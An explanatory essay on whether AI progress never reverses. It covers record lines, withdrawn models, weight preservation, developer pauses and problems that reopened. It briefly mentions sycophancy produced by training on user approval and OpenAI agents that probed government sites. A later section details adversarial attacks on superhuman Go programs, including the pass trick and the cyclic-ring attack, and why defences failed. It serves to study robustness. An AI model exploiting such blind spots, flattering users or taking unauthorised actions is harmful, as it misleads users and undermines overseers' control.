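# Whether AI progress is monotone: plateaus, setbacks and the record of overconfident predictions

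## Three claims about AI progress: that it lasts, never reverses and is steady

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means growth in what computer systems can do: translate a letter, recognise a face, write a program, prove a theorem. People who plan around that growth, from software buyers to governments, often take it to run in one direction only. Mathematicians have a word for such a path. A monotone series never goes down. It may rise slowly, rise in jumps or stand still for years, so long as it does not fall. (Strictly, a series that never goes up is monotone too, but the debate about AI concerns only the rising sort.)

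When people describe AI progress as monotone, they often conflate three claims that need different evidence. Persistence is the claim that once AI can solve a problem, it will always be able to. For example, if machines can read handwritten postcodes reliably today, they will be able to do so at every later date. No reversal is the claim that the best capability available never declines. Steady pace is the claim that capability grows at a roughly constant rate on some stated scale. The scale matters because a quantity that doubles every year has a constant doubling time but grows by a larger amount each year.

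A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. Suppose a field has solved ten problems and all ten stay solved, but on an eleventh the accuracy of the best available system falls from 60% to 40% because a developer has withdrawn a better one. Persistence holds, but the claim of no reversal fails. Now suppose that a decade of rapid gains is followed by a decade in which nothing improves or gets worse. Persistence and no reversal both hold, but steady pace fails. AI research has had lean periods, including the AI winters, when funding and interest fell sharply. A period in which results merely stop coming is evidence against steady pace but not against the other two claims.

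It is not much safer to infer from steady growth that gains last. Steady growth over many years does rule out a large and lasting fall in the quantity measured. But if that quantity is an average over many tasks, performance on some of them can get worse while the average rises.

All three claims concern the level AI has reached, not the distance left to a goal. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 newsletter essay, explains that a goal can seem further away even as AI improves, because people see the full size of some problems only after solving part of them. Its main example is the self-driving car. Driverless vehicles had by then covered millions of miles, and each difficulty engineers overcame led to others that hardly anyone had foreseen, such as pranksters putting traffic cones on the hood or a construction site where a Cruise car stopped in wet concrete. Someone who measured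 progress by the distance left could have concluded that the field was going backwards in years when no capability fell.

### How developers train and test models

Most of the current argument is about large language models, programs that learn from text and produce text. Developers train them in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and gains most of its general knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model with a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

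The scores often come from people. Developers pay raters to choose between possible answers, and they also tune models on the reactions of ordinary users. Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025) reports that users spend more time with chatbots that compliment them, so training on their preferences can favour agreeable answers over correct ones, a fault known as sycophancy. Because all the stages of training adjust the same model, a round that raises one measure can lower another.

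A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. Such models arrived in 2024 and added a second source of improvement. Mollick (2024), in *Scaling*, distinguished between the gains from training larger models and the gains from letting a finished model spend more computation on each problem. A model therefore no longer has a single level of ability, since its score depends partly on how long it may think.

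Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand mathematics questions scored by the number of right answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model can drop out of the frontier without losing any ability, because other models have passed it.

### Whose progress

A claim that progress never reverses is incomplete unless it specifies what is progressing. Usually this is the record line, the best score that any system has achieved up to each date. A customer has more reason to care about the best model on sale, because a customer can't use a record-setting system that has been withdrawn or was never released. Most people use one product under one brand name and notice whether it gets better or worse. Progress can also be measured on each task separately, which is what matters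 to a hospital or a translation agency that bought a system to do one job.

A single product can also contain several models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it gave several models of very different strength the same name. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted a complaint about this from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. Mollick pointed out that the strongest version led an independent ranking, yet a user who did not pay to choose the model would "sometimes get the best available AI" and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within one conversation. The release raised the record line, but whether the product improved depended on who was using it and when.

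Progress on a single task can also differ from the general trend. At a 2026 event held by the software company Sana Labs, Mollick said that AI abilities usually expand in all directions, with coding improving steadily and exponentially. Reasoning models broke this pattern by suddenly doing well at tasks AI had been bad at. In his judgement, AI's long-form fiction stayed bad throughout, full of clichés and weak on plot.

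This invented example shows how far the four kinds of progress can diverge. One company sells an AI system called Alder, and another sells one called Birch. Each new version replaces the previous one, which is no longer sold. A benchmark scores every version from 0 to 100 on translation, coding and arithmetic, and the overall score is the average of the three. A task counts as solved at 90 or above.

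| Release | Translation | Coding | Arithmetic | Average | Record line | Best on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alder 1 | 60 | 40 | 92 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2. Birch 1 | 70 | 50 | 93 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| 3. Alder 2 | 82 | 70 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 4. Alder 3 | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 76 | 71 |
| 5. Birch 2 | 95 | 89 | 74 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

The record line runs 64, 71, 76, 76, 86 and never falls. It stays flat at the fourth release, when Alder 3 replaced Alder 2, but the product Alder's customers used dropped from 76 to 70 and got worse on all three tasks. The best score on sale also fell, from 76 to 71, because Alder 2 was gone and the strongest model left was the older Birch 1.

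Arithmetic fares worst. Birch 1 solved it with a score of 93, but when Birch 2 replaced Birch 1, the best arithmetic score among models on sale fell to 74. That release, the fifth, also brought the largest jump in the record line. A separate record line for arithmetic would not have shown the loss either, because it would still stand at 93, the score of a model that is no longer sold. Arithmetic has "stayed solved" only if a retired system counts.

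### Why a record line cannot fall

None of this comes from a clever choice of numbers. If S(t) is the score of the release at step t, and R(t) is the record line, then by definition

R(t+1) = max(R(t), S(t+1)).

R(t+1) is the larger of R(t) and the new system's score, so it can't be lower than R(t). The record line would be flat if every later release were worse than the first, or if every laboratory closed.

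The record line therefore cannot be evidence that progress never reverses. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and a record line cannot fall in either case. Testing the claim requires series that can go down: the best system people can use at each date, successive versions of one product, or scores on individual tasks.

A record line, which tracks the best score so far, can climb even without progress. Suppose each release's score were drawn at random from the same range. The latest of n releases would then be the best so far with probability 1/n, because the highest score is equally likely to be in any position. Over five releases, the expected number of records, counting the first, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3. Over a hundred releases it is about 5.2. Records set by luck soon become rare, so a record line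 that keeps climbing at an undiminished rate is good evidence of real improvement. Its slope therefore bears on whether the pace is steady, but the lack of a fall is no evidence about reversals, because a record line cannot fall.

### "The worst AI you will ever use"

The popular form of the claim is Ethan Mollick's. His guide to working with AI, *Co-Intelligence* (Portfolio, April 2024), is built around four rules. The lawyer Ralph Losey lists them in his review, *Navigating the AI Frontier*, and the fourth is to assume that "this is the worst AI you will ever use". The book also predicts outright that whatever AI the reader is using now "is going to be the worst AI you will ever use", a sentence the writer Derek Sivers copied into his reading notes, *Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick*.

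Mollick often uses the saying as practical advice rather than as a prediction, and an assumption can be worth acting on even if it sometimes turns out wrong. In a 2024 podcast interview with Stanford Seed, a Stanford programme for entrepreneurs, he went straight from the saying to startups that were building their business around the shortcomings of current models, and he doubted that this was a good bet on the future. The host had just given the saying a stronger reading, in which present AI would be nothing compared with what was coming, perhaps as soon as the following week. Mollick had not claimed that, and earlier in the interview he had said, "We don't know how good AI is going to get."

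Read as a prediction, the saying claims that AI progress never reverses. This is a demanding claim because it covers whatever AI "you" will use, which includes each person's own products as well as the best system in the world. The saying does not claim that every gain lasts, since a system can be better overall and worse at one task. It also does not claim that progress is steady. It would remain true if improvement slowed greatly or, strictly, even if it stopped, because later AI would then be no worse than today's.

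Mollick does expect further progress. According to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting-industry site, he said in a video that no further change was the least likely of four futures. The others were linear growth, exponential growth, and artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine better than people at almost all tasks. Accounts differ on how he ranks these three. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that he considers linear and exponential growth the two most likely, while according to Losey's review he considers slow growth unlikely too. The saying does not depend on these forecasts about pace. Big Think, which made the video, also quotes him as saying, "We don't know how far it's going to go."

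He supports the saying by arguing that even if work on the underlying models stopped at once, there would be another ten years of gains from connecting them to tools and fitting them to particular industries. This argument is stronger than an extrapolation from recent releases because it doesn't depend on a new breakthrough or larger models. It does depend on the existing models remaining available, and on whatever people build around them helping more often than it hurts.

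Critics of the saying often attack a different claim. An online course called The Bullshit Machines accuses optimists of the "first-step fallacy", the belief that large recent gains make still larger ones inevitable. One of its examples of a weakness, that language models could not yet do mathematics, is now out of date. The course is still right that past gains do not guarantee larger ones, but a halt in growth would not make future AI worse than today's. Similarly, Prospect cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who suggests that AI may be following an S-curve, with a burst of improvement that then levels out. If Marcus is right, progress is not steady, but an S-curve is monotone, so the claim that progress never reverses is unaffected.

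Prospect's other argument does count against the claim that AI progress never reverses. The magazine argues that web search is worse than it was a decade ago, although the search companies' servers and algorithms have improved, because spammers and marketers adapted faster and filled the web with pages designed to rank well. A modern search engine might well beat an older one on a fixed benchmark from ten years ago, even though people looking something up now get worse results. AI systems that draw on the web face the same pressure, and Prospect reports that search-optimisation specialists are already selling ways to influence them. Owners can also make a product worse on purpose. Prospect's example is Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, which had named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. After Musk objected, its answer changed overnight to low birth rates.

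In June 2026 the best AI on sale got worse because of government action. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and that its other models would stay available. Customers had to use those weaker models for weeks, so the AI many of them had been using was not the worst they would ever use. Mollick (2026), in *The twilight of the chatbots*, noted that government action had temporarily stopped access to two of the most powerful models, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

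The reversal was short. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reported the end of a "weekslong dispute". The reversal disproves the claim that progress never reverses if that claim is a strict rule about the best model on sale, but not if it is a rough description of the trend over years. It also doesn't contradict the claim that progress lasts, if progress means what people know how to build. Nobody had forgotten how to make Fable 5, and a change of policy was enough to bring it back.

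## The argument that a solved problem stays solved

Fable 5 came back quickly in 2026 because the model still existed while its customers were locked out. People who believe that AI problems stay solved think this is the normal case. Their argument has four premises:

1. The solution survives as published methods, code and stored model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves.
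2. People can run it again at equal or lower cost.
3. Many independent groups hold it, so no single failure erases it.
4. Developers have reason to use it and to release only improvements.

The first three premises are about whether anyone could still solve the problem. Only the last is about whether anyone will.

### What a file preserves

A trained model is a file. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Forkast reported that people can copy the 1.4 terabytes of weights and run the model on machines with no outside connection. A copy made in 2036 would be identical to the original, without anyone having to practise or remember anything in the meantime.

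Older technologies depended far more on people. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether the world could lose the ability to build nuclear bombs even though the physics is widely published. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the distinction they rely on between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge hasn't been put into words, and perhaps can't be, so it passes mostly from person to person.

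MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from the history of weapons programmes and from designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they retold Edward Teller's story that Eugene Wigner had advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work.

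The Soviet bomb is a partial test of whether documents are enough to reproduce a technology. Spies passed Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its close copy until August 1949. But much of that time went into producing the plutonium, so the delay does not show how much know-how the documents lacked.

Whole societies may also lose skills without deciding to. Over about 8,000 years, the people of Tasmania stopped making a series of useful things, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained this by the small number of people left on the island after the sea cut it off from Australia. In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount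 α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so now and then a learner surpasses the expert. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with N, because a lucky improvement is more likely when more people are trying. Skill rises only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). With invented values, a simple skill with α/β = 3 needs 12 learners, while a hard one with α/β = 7 needs about 616. An isolated group of 200 would keep the simple skill and gradually lose the hard one. *Chapter 13 Demography*, from an online textbook, points out that in this model the same process of learning preserves some skills and destroys others.

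Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objected that Henrich's model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they choose whom to copy. Henrich's result largely held up when Vaesen tried other assumptions, but a later model that built on it did not. The archaeology is harder to settle, because a tool that disappears from the record looks the same whether people forgot how to make it or no longer wanted it.

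Most of this problem doesn't apply to model weights. A language model's skill at translation is tacit in that nobody can put into words how it translates a sentence, but a computer can copy the file of weights without error. Since copying leaves no loss of skill for lucky learners to make up, a population of one is enough to preserve it. Someone still has to maintain software that can read the file and chips with enough memory to run the model.

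A model's weights do not record how to make the next model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the gains of K3.1 Pro, which succeeded K3 in October 2026, to a much larger round of reinforcement learning. Engineers reworked the training software, the scheduling of runs and the checks on the practice environments, among other things, to make this possible. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the company gave no information about training data, computing power or changes to the model's architecture, so outsiders cannot trace the gains to anything more specific. If Moonshot's engineers left, another team would have to rediscover much of the method that produced K3.1 Pro. Anyone with the weights could still run the model, so a field can keep solving a problem after losing the knowledge of how the solution was made, as long as the problem doesn't change.

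### Running an old model again

Training is usually the expensive part of a model, and it has to happen only once. After that, the cost of running the model should fall as chips and software improve. Prices are consistent with this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. That is 33% less than it charges for K3, an older and weaker model of about the same size. Companies sometimes sell at a loss to win customers, so a lower price doesn't always mean a lower cost. But anyone who finds a supplier too expensive can run K3 on their own machines.

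Closed models are different because they run only where their owner allows. Keeping an old model in service takes up chips and staff that a newer one could use, so companies retire old models. OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and has not published their weights. The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 is still available, but outsiders can't repeat its experiments on the original models.

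The weights of a retired model may well survive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise protects a model that solved a problem from deletion, but it does not require Anthropic to let anyone use that model.

For most purposes this matters little. Models that anyone can download now do better than GPT-3 at nearly everything people used it for, and more cheaply. But it does matter to people who need one particular model, such as a researcher who wants to reproduce an old result, or a business that built a product around one model's behavior and finds that the replacement behaves differently.

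### How many groups hold the solution

Suppose that ten groups hold a solution and each has a 20% chance of losing it over some period. If their losses are independent, the chance that all ten lose it is 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. If there is also a 1% chance of an event that would make every group lose it, the risk of total loss rises to about 1%, and adding an eleventh group barely reduces it. Once more than a handful of groups hold a solution, the risk of losing it depends mainly on whether they could all fail for the same reason.

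Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) argued in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that large populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose technology by chance. AI has a large population of developers, and the leading groups are close in capability. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

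The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models trail frontier models by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If a closed model disappeared for good, open models would probably match its general ability within a year. The estimate is for overall performance, though, and open models may take longer to match some individual skills.

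Once an ability reaches open models, it is very hard to remove. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. The institute warned that the growing hacking ability of such models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". According to the argument for persistence, every other ability is just as lasting.

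The groups may not be independent, however. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, of training K3 on Fable's best outputs. If open developers keep up this way, they depend on the closed companies for new abilities, though they have their own copies of existing ones. Those copies would remain usable if the company they came from failed, but not through a long breakdown in the supply of advanced chips, which only a few manufacturers can make and every holder eventually needs to replace.

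### Holding back on purpose

Competition gives developers a strong reason to use every ability they have. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company that sold a worse model than its last one would risk losing customers to a rival within weeks. Developers sometimes release a worse model by accident, but deliberate restraint is a more direct test of their motives.

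Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is an unusually well-measured example. During development, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company traced this to security material in its mid-training data and its reinforcement learning tasks. As Maier describes, the company removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, so removing the material doubled the failure rate.

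K3.1 Pro was still much better at hacking, however, than K3, which Constantin reports had solved 33.3% of the tasks. The cuts did stop K3.1 Pro from setting a record among open models, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7% on the same test. That was close to what Moonshot intended, because according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot therefore released a smaller improvement than it could have. The cuts are also reversible, because anyone with the weights can try to restore the missing skill with further training.

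In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted as the second in three months.

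During the second pause OpenAI also delayed the release of a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was better at sticking with a task, but the company had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised actions.

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for a model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It did so mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Readers of StanislavKrym's post were less sure, and one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pre-training and would now use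 its computers for the later stages anyway.

Even if the delay was entirely voluntary, it may have changed little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so ideas from the intervening weeks can go into the later run.

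The same group expects more from a rule Anthropic is trying out, which is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. If the rule stayed in force throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the group's model predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months. They explain that the effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

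All these estimates depend on one group's model of how AI speeds up its own development, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. They also concern only the pace of progress. None of the pauses made a solved problem unsolved, and none of the companies proposed to give up an ability permanently. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

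### "Cannot be lost" and "will be kept in use"

A solution cannot be lost as long as one intact copy exists and somebody has the means to run it. A model with public weights meets this condition very easily. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament means taking apart a system of materials, skills and institutions, and letting tacit knowledge fade. Letting knowledge fade would do much less to an open AI model, because the file would still work after its makers had forgotten how they built it. A government that wanted to eliminate the capability would have to find every copy or control the chips needed to run them.

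Whether a solution stays in use is a separate question. Somebody has to pay for the machines, the owner and the government have to allow it, and users have to prefer it to the alternatives. Any of these conditions can change quickly. K3's weights, for example, could be stored for decades without anyone using them.

A capability that goes unused is sometimes lost. On MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, losing the ability to design nuclear weapons would take about as long as the last designers' careers. An unused open model survives as long as people keep copying it to new disks. A retired closed model is easier to lose, because its owner may hold the only copies and could delete them or go bankrupt. But a hospital that relied on the closed model loses its solution the day the owner switches it off, even if the weights are still in storage.

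## What counts as solved, and solved problems that reopened

An intact file of model weights preserves a system's faults as exactly as its skills. Whether the system goes on solving a problem therefore depends partly on what people meant when they called the problem solved. They may mean any of four things:

1. **Proved for every case.** A mathematical argument rules out failure on any possible input.
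2. **Better than people on average.** Over a typical run of cases, the system makes fewer mistakes than people do, or beats them more often than not.
3. **Reliable on new data.** The system still does well when the cases come from a somewhat different source than the ones its developers used.
4. **Reliable against an opponent.** The system still does well when someone is searching for the cases it gets wrong.

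The last three differ in who or what chooses the cases. Suppose a program gives the right answer in 9,999 of 10,000 possible situations. If the situations come up at random, it fails on average once in ten thousand tries. If an opponent knows the one bad situation and can steer the program into it, the program fails every time. The average standard measures how often a system fails on the usual cases, and the new-data standard measures how often it fails on different cases. The opponent standard depends on whether an opponent can find any case where the system fails. A proof establishes that the system doesn't fail in any case.

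A proof will almost certainly continue to hold, but reliability against an opponent may well not last, because one new idea can be enough to end it.

### Problems solved by proof

Checkers met two of these standards, thirteen years apart. According to Science News, a program called Chinook won the world championship in 1994, using rules of thumb to guess the best move. A stronger player might still have appeared, or someone might have found positions where the rules of thumb failed. In 2007 Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989.

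Proving that checkers is a draw didn't require examining all of its roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, although Science News reported that the program had done so. To show that one side can always hold a draw, the program has to consider every move the opponent could make, but it needs only one good reply to each and can ignore everything that would follow from the other replies. *Checkers is a draw* (Chow, 2007), a post to a mailing list of logicians, points out that the computation therefore gives perfect play from any position only when few pieces are left on the board. From the normal starting position, a program that follows the proof cannot lose. Only a mistake in the computation could reopen that result, and Schaeffer's team put the computation online.

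A more recent proof leaves even less room for mistakes. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was long the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Using separate computer checks, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that followed on 25 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann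 Hypothesis*, 2026).

A checked proof can still mislead if the formal statement does not mean what mathematicians think it means. Such a mismatch is very unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians could examine the formal statement well over a year before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that had already added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

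Mathematicians can also build on checked results without redoing them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants formalised the prime number theorem, an old result, and explains that future researchers can use the intermediate results "perpetually". The Riemann hypothesis would likewise stay proved if Anthropic withdrew the model that helped find the proof, although people would lose that model's ability to prove other things.

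### How people beat superhuman Go programs

Go is far too large for a proof like the one for checkers, so the claim that it is solved rests on results against people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Lee's 78th move in the game AlphaGo lost fell outside what the program had calculated, and it made a string of elementary mistakes before resigning. In 2017 an improved version won 60 online games in a row and then beat Ke Jie, the Chinese champion, three games to none. Professionals came to accept that nobody could beat the best programs and began using them as teachers.

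One of those programs is KataGo, which anyone can download. It learned Go by playing against itself. It chooses moves using a neural network to evaluate positions and a search to look ahead, and it plays better when it examines more positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo is much stronger than any human player when it examines about 4,000 positions per move, and then trained another program to beat it.

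The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and had the attacking program play against it repeatedly. The attacker learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its weights. The attacker would have had trouble learning if it lost every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

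A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attack got KataGo to pass while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

So the researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program. It found the "cyclic" attack, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72%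 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a researcher and novice player, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in two games from *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats world champions. Go players therefore can't be ranked so that the higher one always wins, and KataGo's victories over the best players did not show that it could beat every weaker one.

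People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, studied the attacker's games, then played without computer help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* ranks him one level below the top amateurs. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other top programs, including some trained independently of KataGo.

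### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched only lightly. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

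Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was an arms race: over nine rounds, they alternately trained an attacker to beat the defender and the defender to beat that attacker. The other replaced the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, and some people suspected that it therefore misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New attackers beat all of them:

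| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

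The rows are not a strict ranking of defences, because the researchers spent different amounts of computing power on the attacks. Still, the defences helped somewhat. One attacker beat the arms-race defender in 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that training a program against any one fixed attack took little computing power, but the training did not generalize to similar attacks. To a person, a ring with a small group of stones inside it looks much like a ring with a large one, and both are easy to defend, but the defended programs learned to handle one and kept losing to the other.

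KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. It would needlessly give away two stones in a spot where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. An attack exploiting this won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when it searched more.

The failure of the vision transformer shows that convolutional networks are not the only source of the problem. A likelier cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its blind spots. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) had some success combining the two network types, and the combined network judged rings more accurately. According to Tseng and colleagues, this network was more robust but still vulnerable. If self-play is to blame, training against a varied population of opponents might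 help more. In a simpler two-player game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that programs trained this way were harder to exploit than one trained alone. But each of them eventually lost more than half its games to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

Ordinary matches don't reveal this kind of weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs for a card game. Some that were nearly equal when they played each other differed by 28 percentage points against opponents trained to exploit them. The researchers trained only one such opponent per program, so the figure is rough.

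Ke Jie now says that people can beat the best Go programs. In an August 2026 livestream, reported in 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said a person can win by playing like a fool, making messy moves that the program follows until it is lost. He was sure he would have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 had he known this. Nobody can check his claim because DeepMind retired AlphaGo, but it is plausible. Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and won 65% of games when the copy examined 800 positions per move.

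The programs have kept their lead in ordinary play, however. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts that advantage at about 18.5 points before the first move. Shin also had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won without a trick, and the Korean newspaper 서울신문, in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), credits his strategy of avoiding fights and holding territory. Observers had thought even one win would be a success, so the programs' lead may be smaller than they had believed. But no one concluded that Shin could win without the head start.

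### Image recognition on new photographs

A system can also fail without an opponent, because the cases it faces have changed. Researchers call this distribution shift. The best-known test of it concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the main benchmark for image recognition for years. By some measures, the best models had passed human accuracy on it.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, and paid workers to check the labels under the same instructions. Every model they tried did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. When models were allowed five guesses per picture, the best model's drop was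 equal to about five years of progress.

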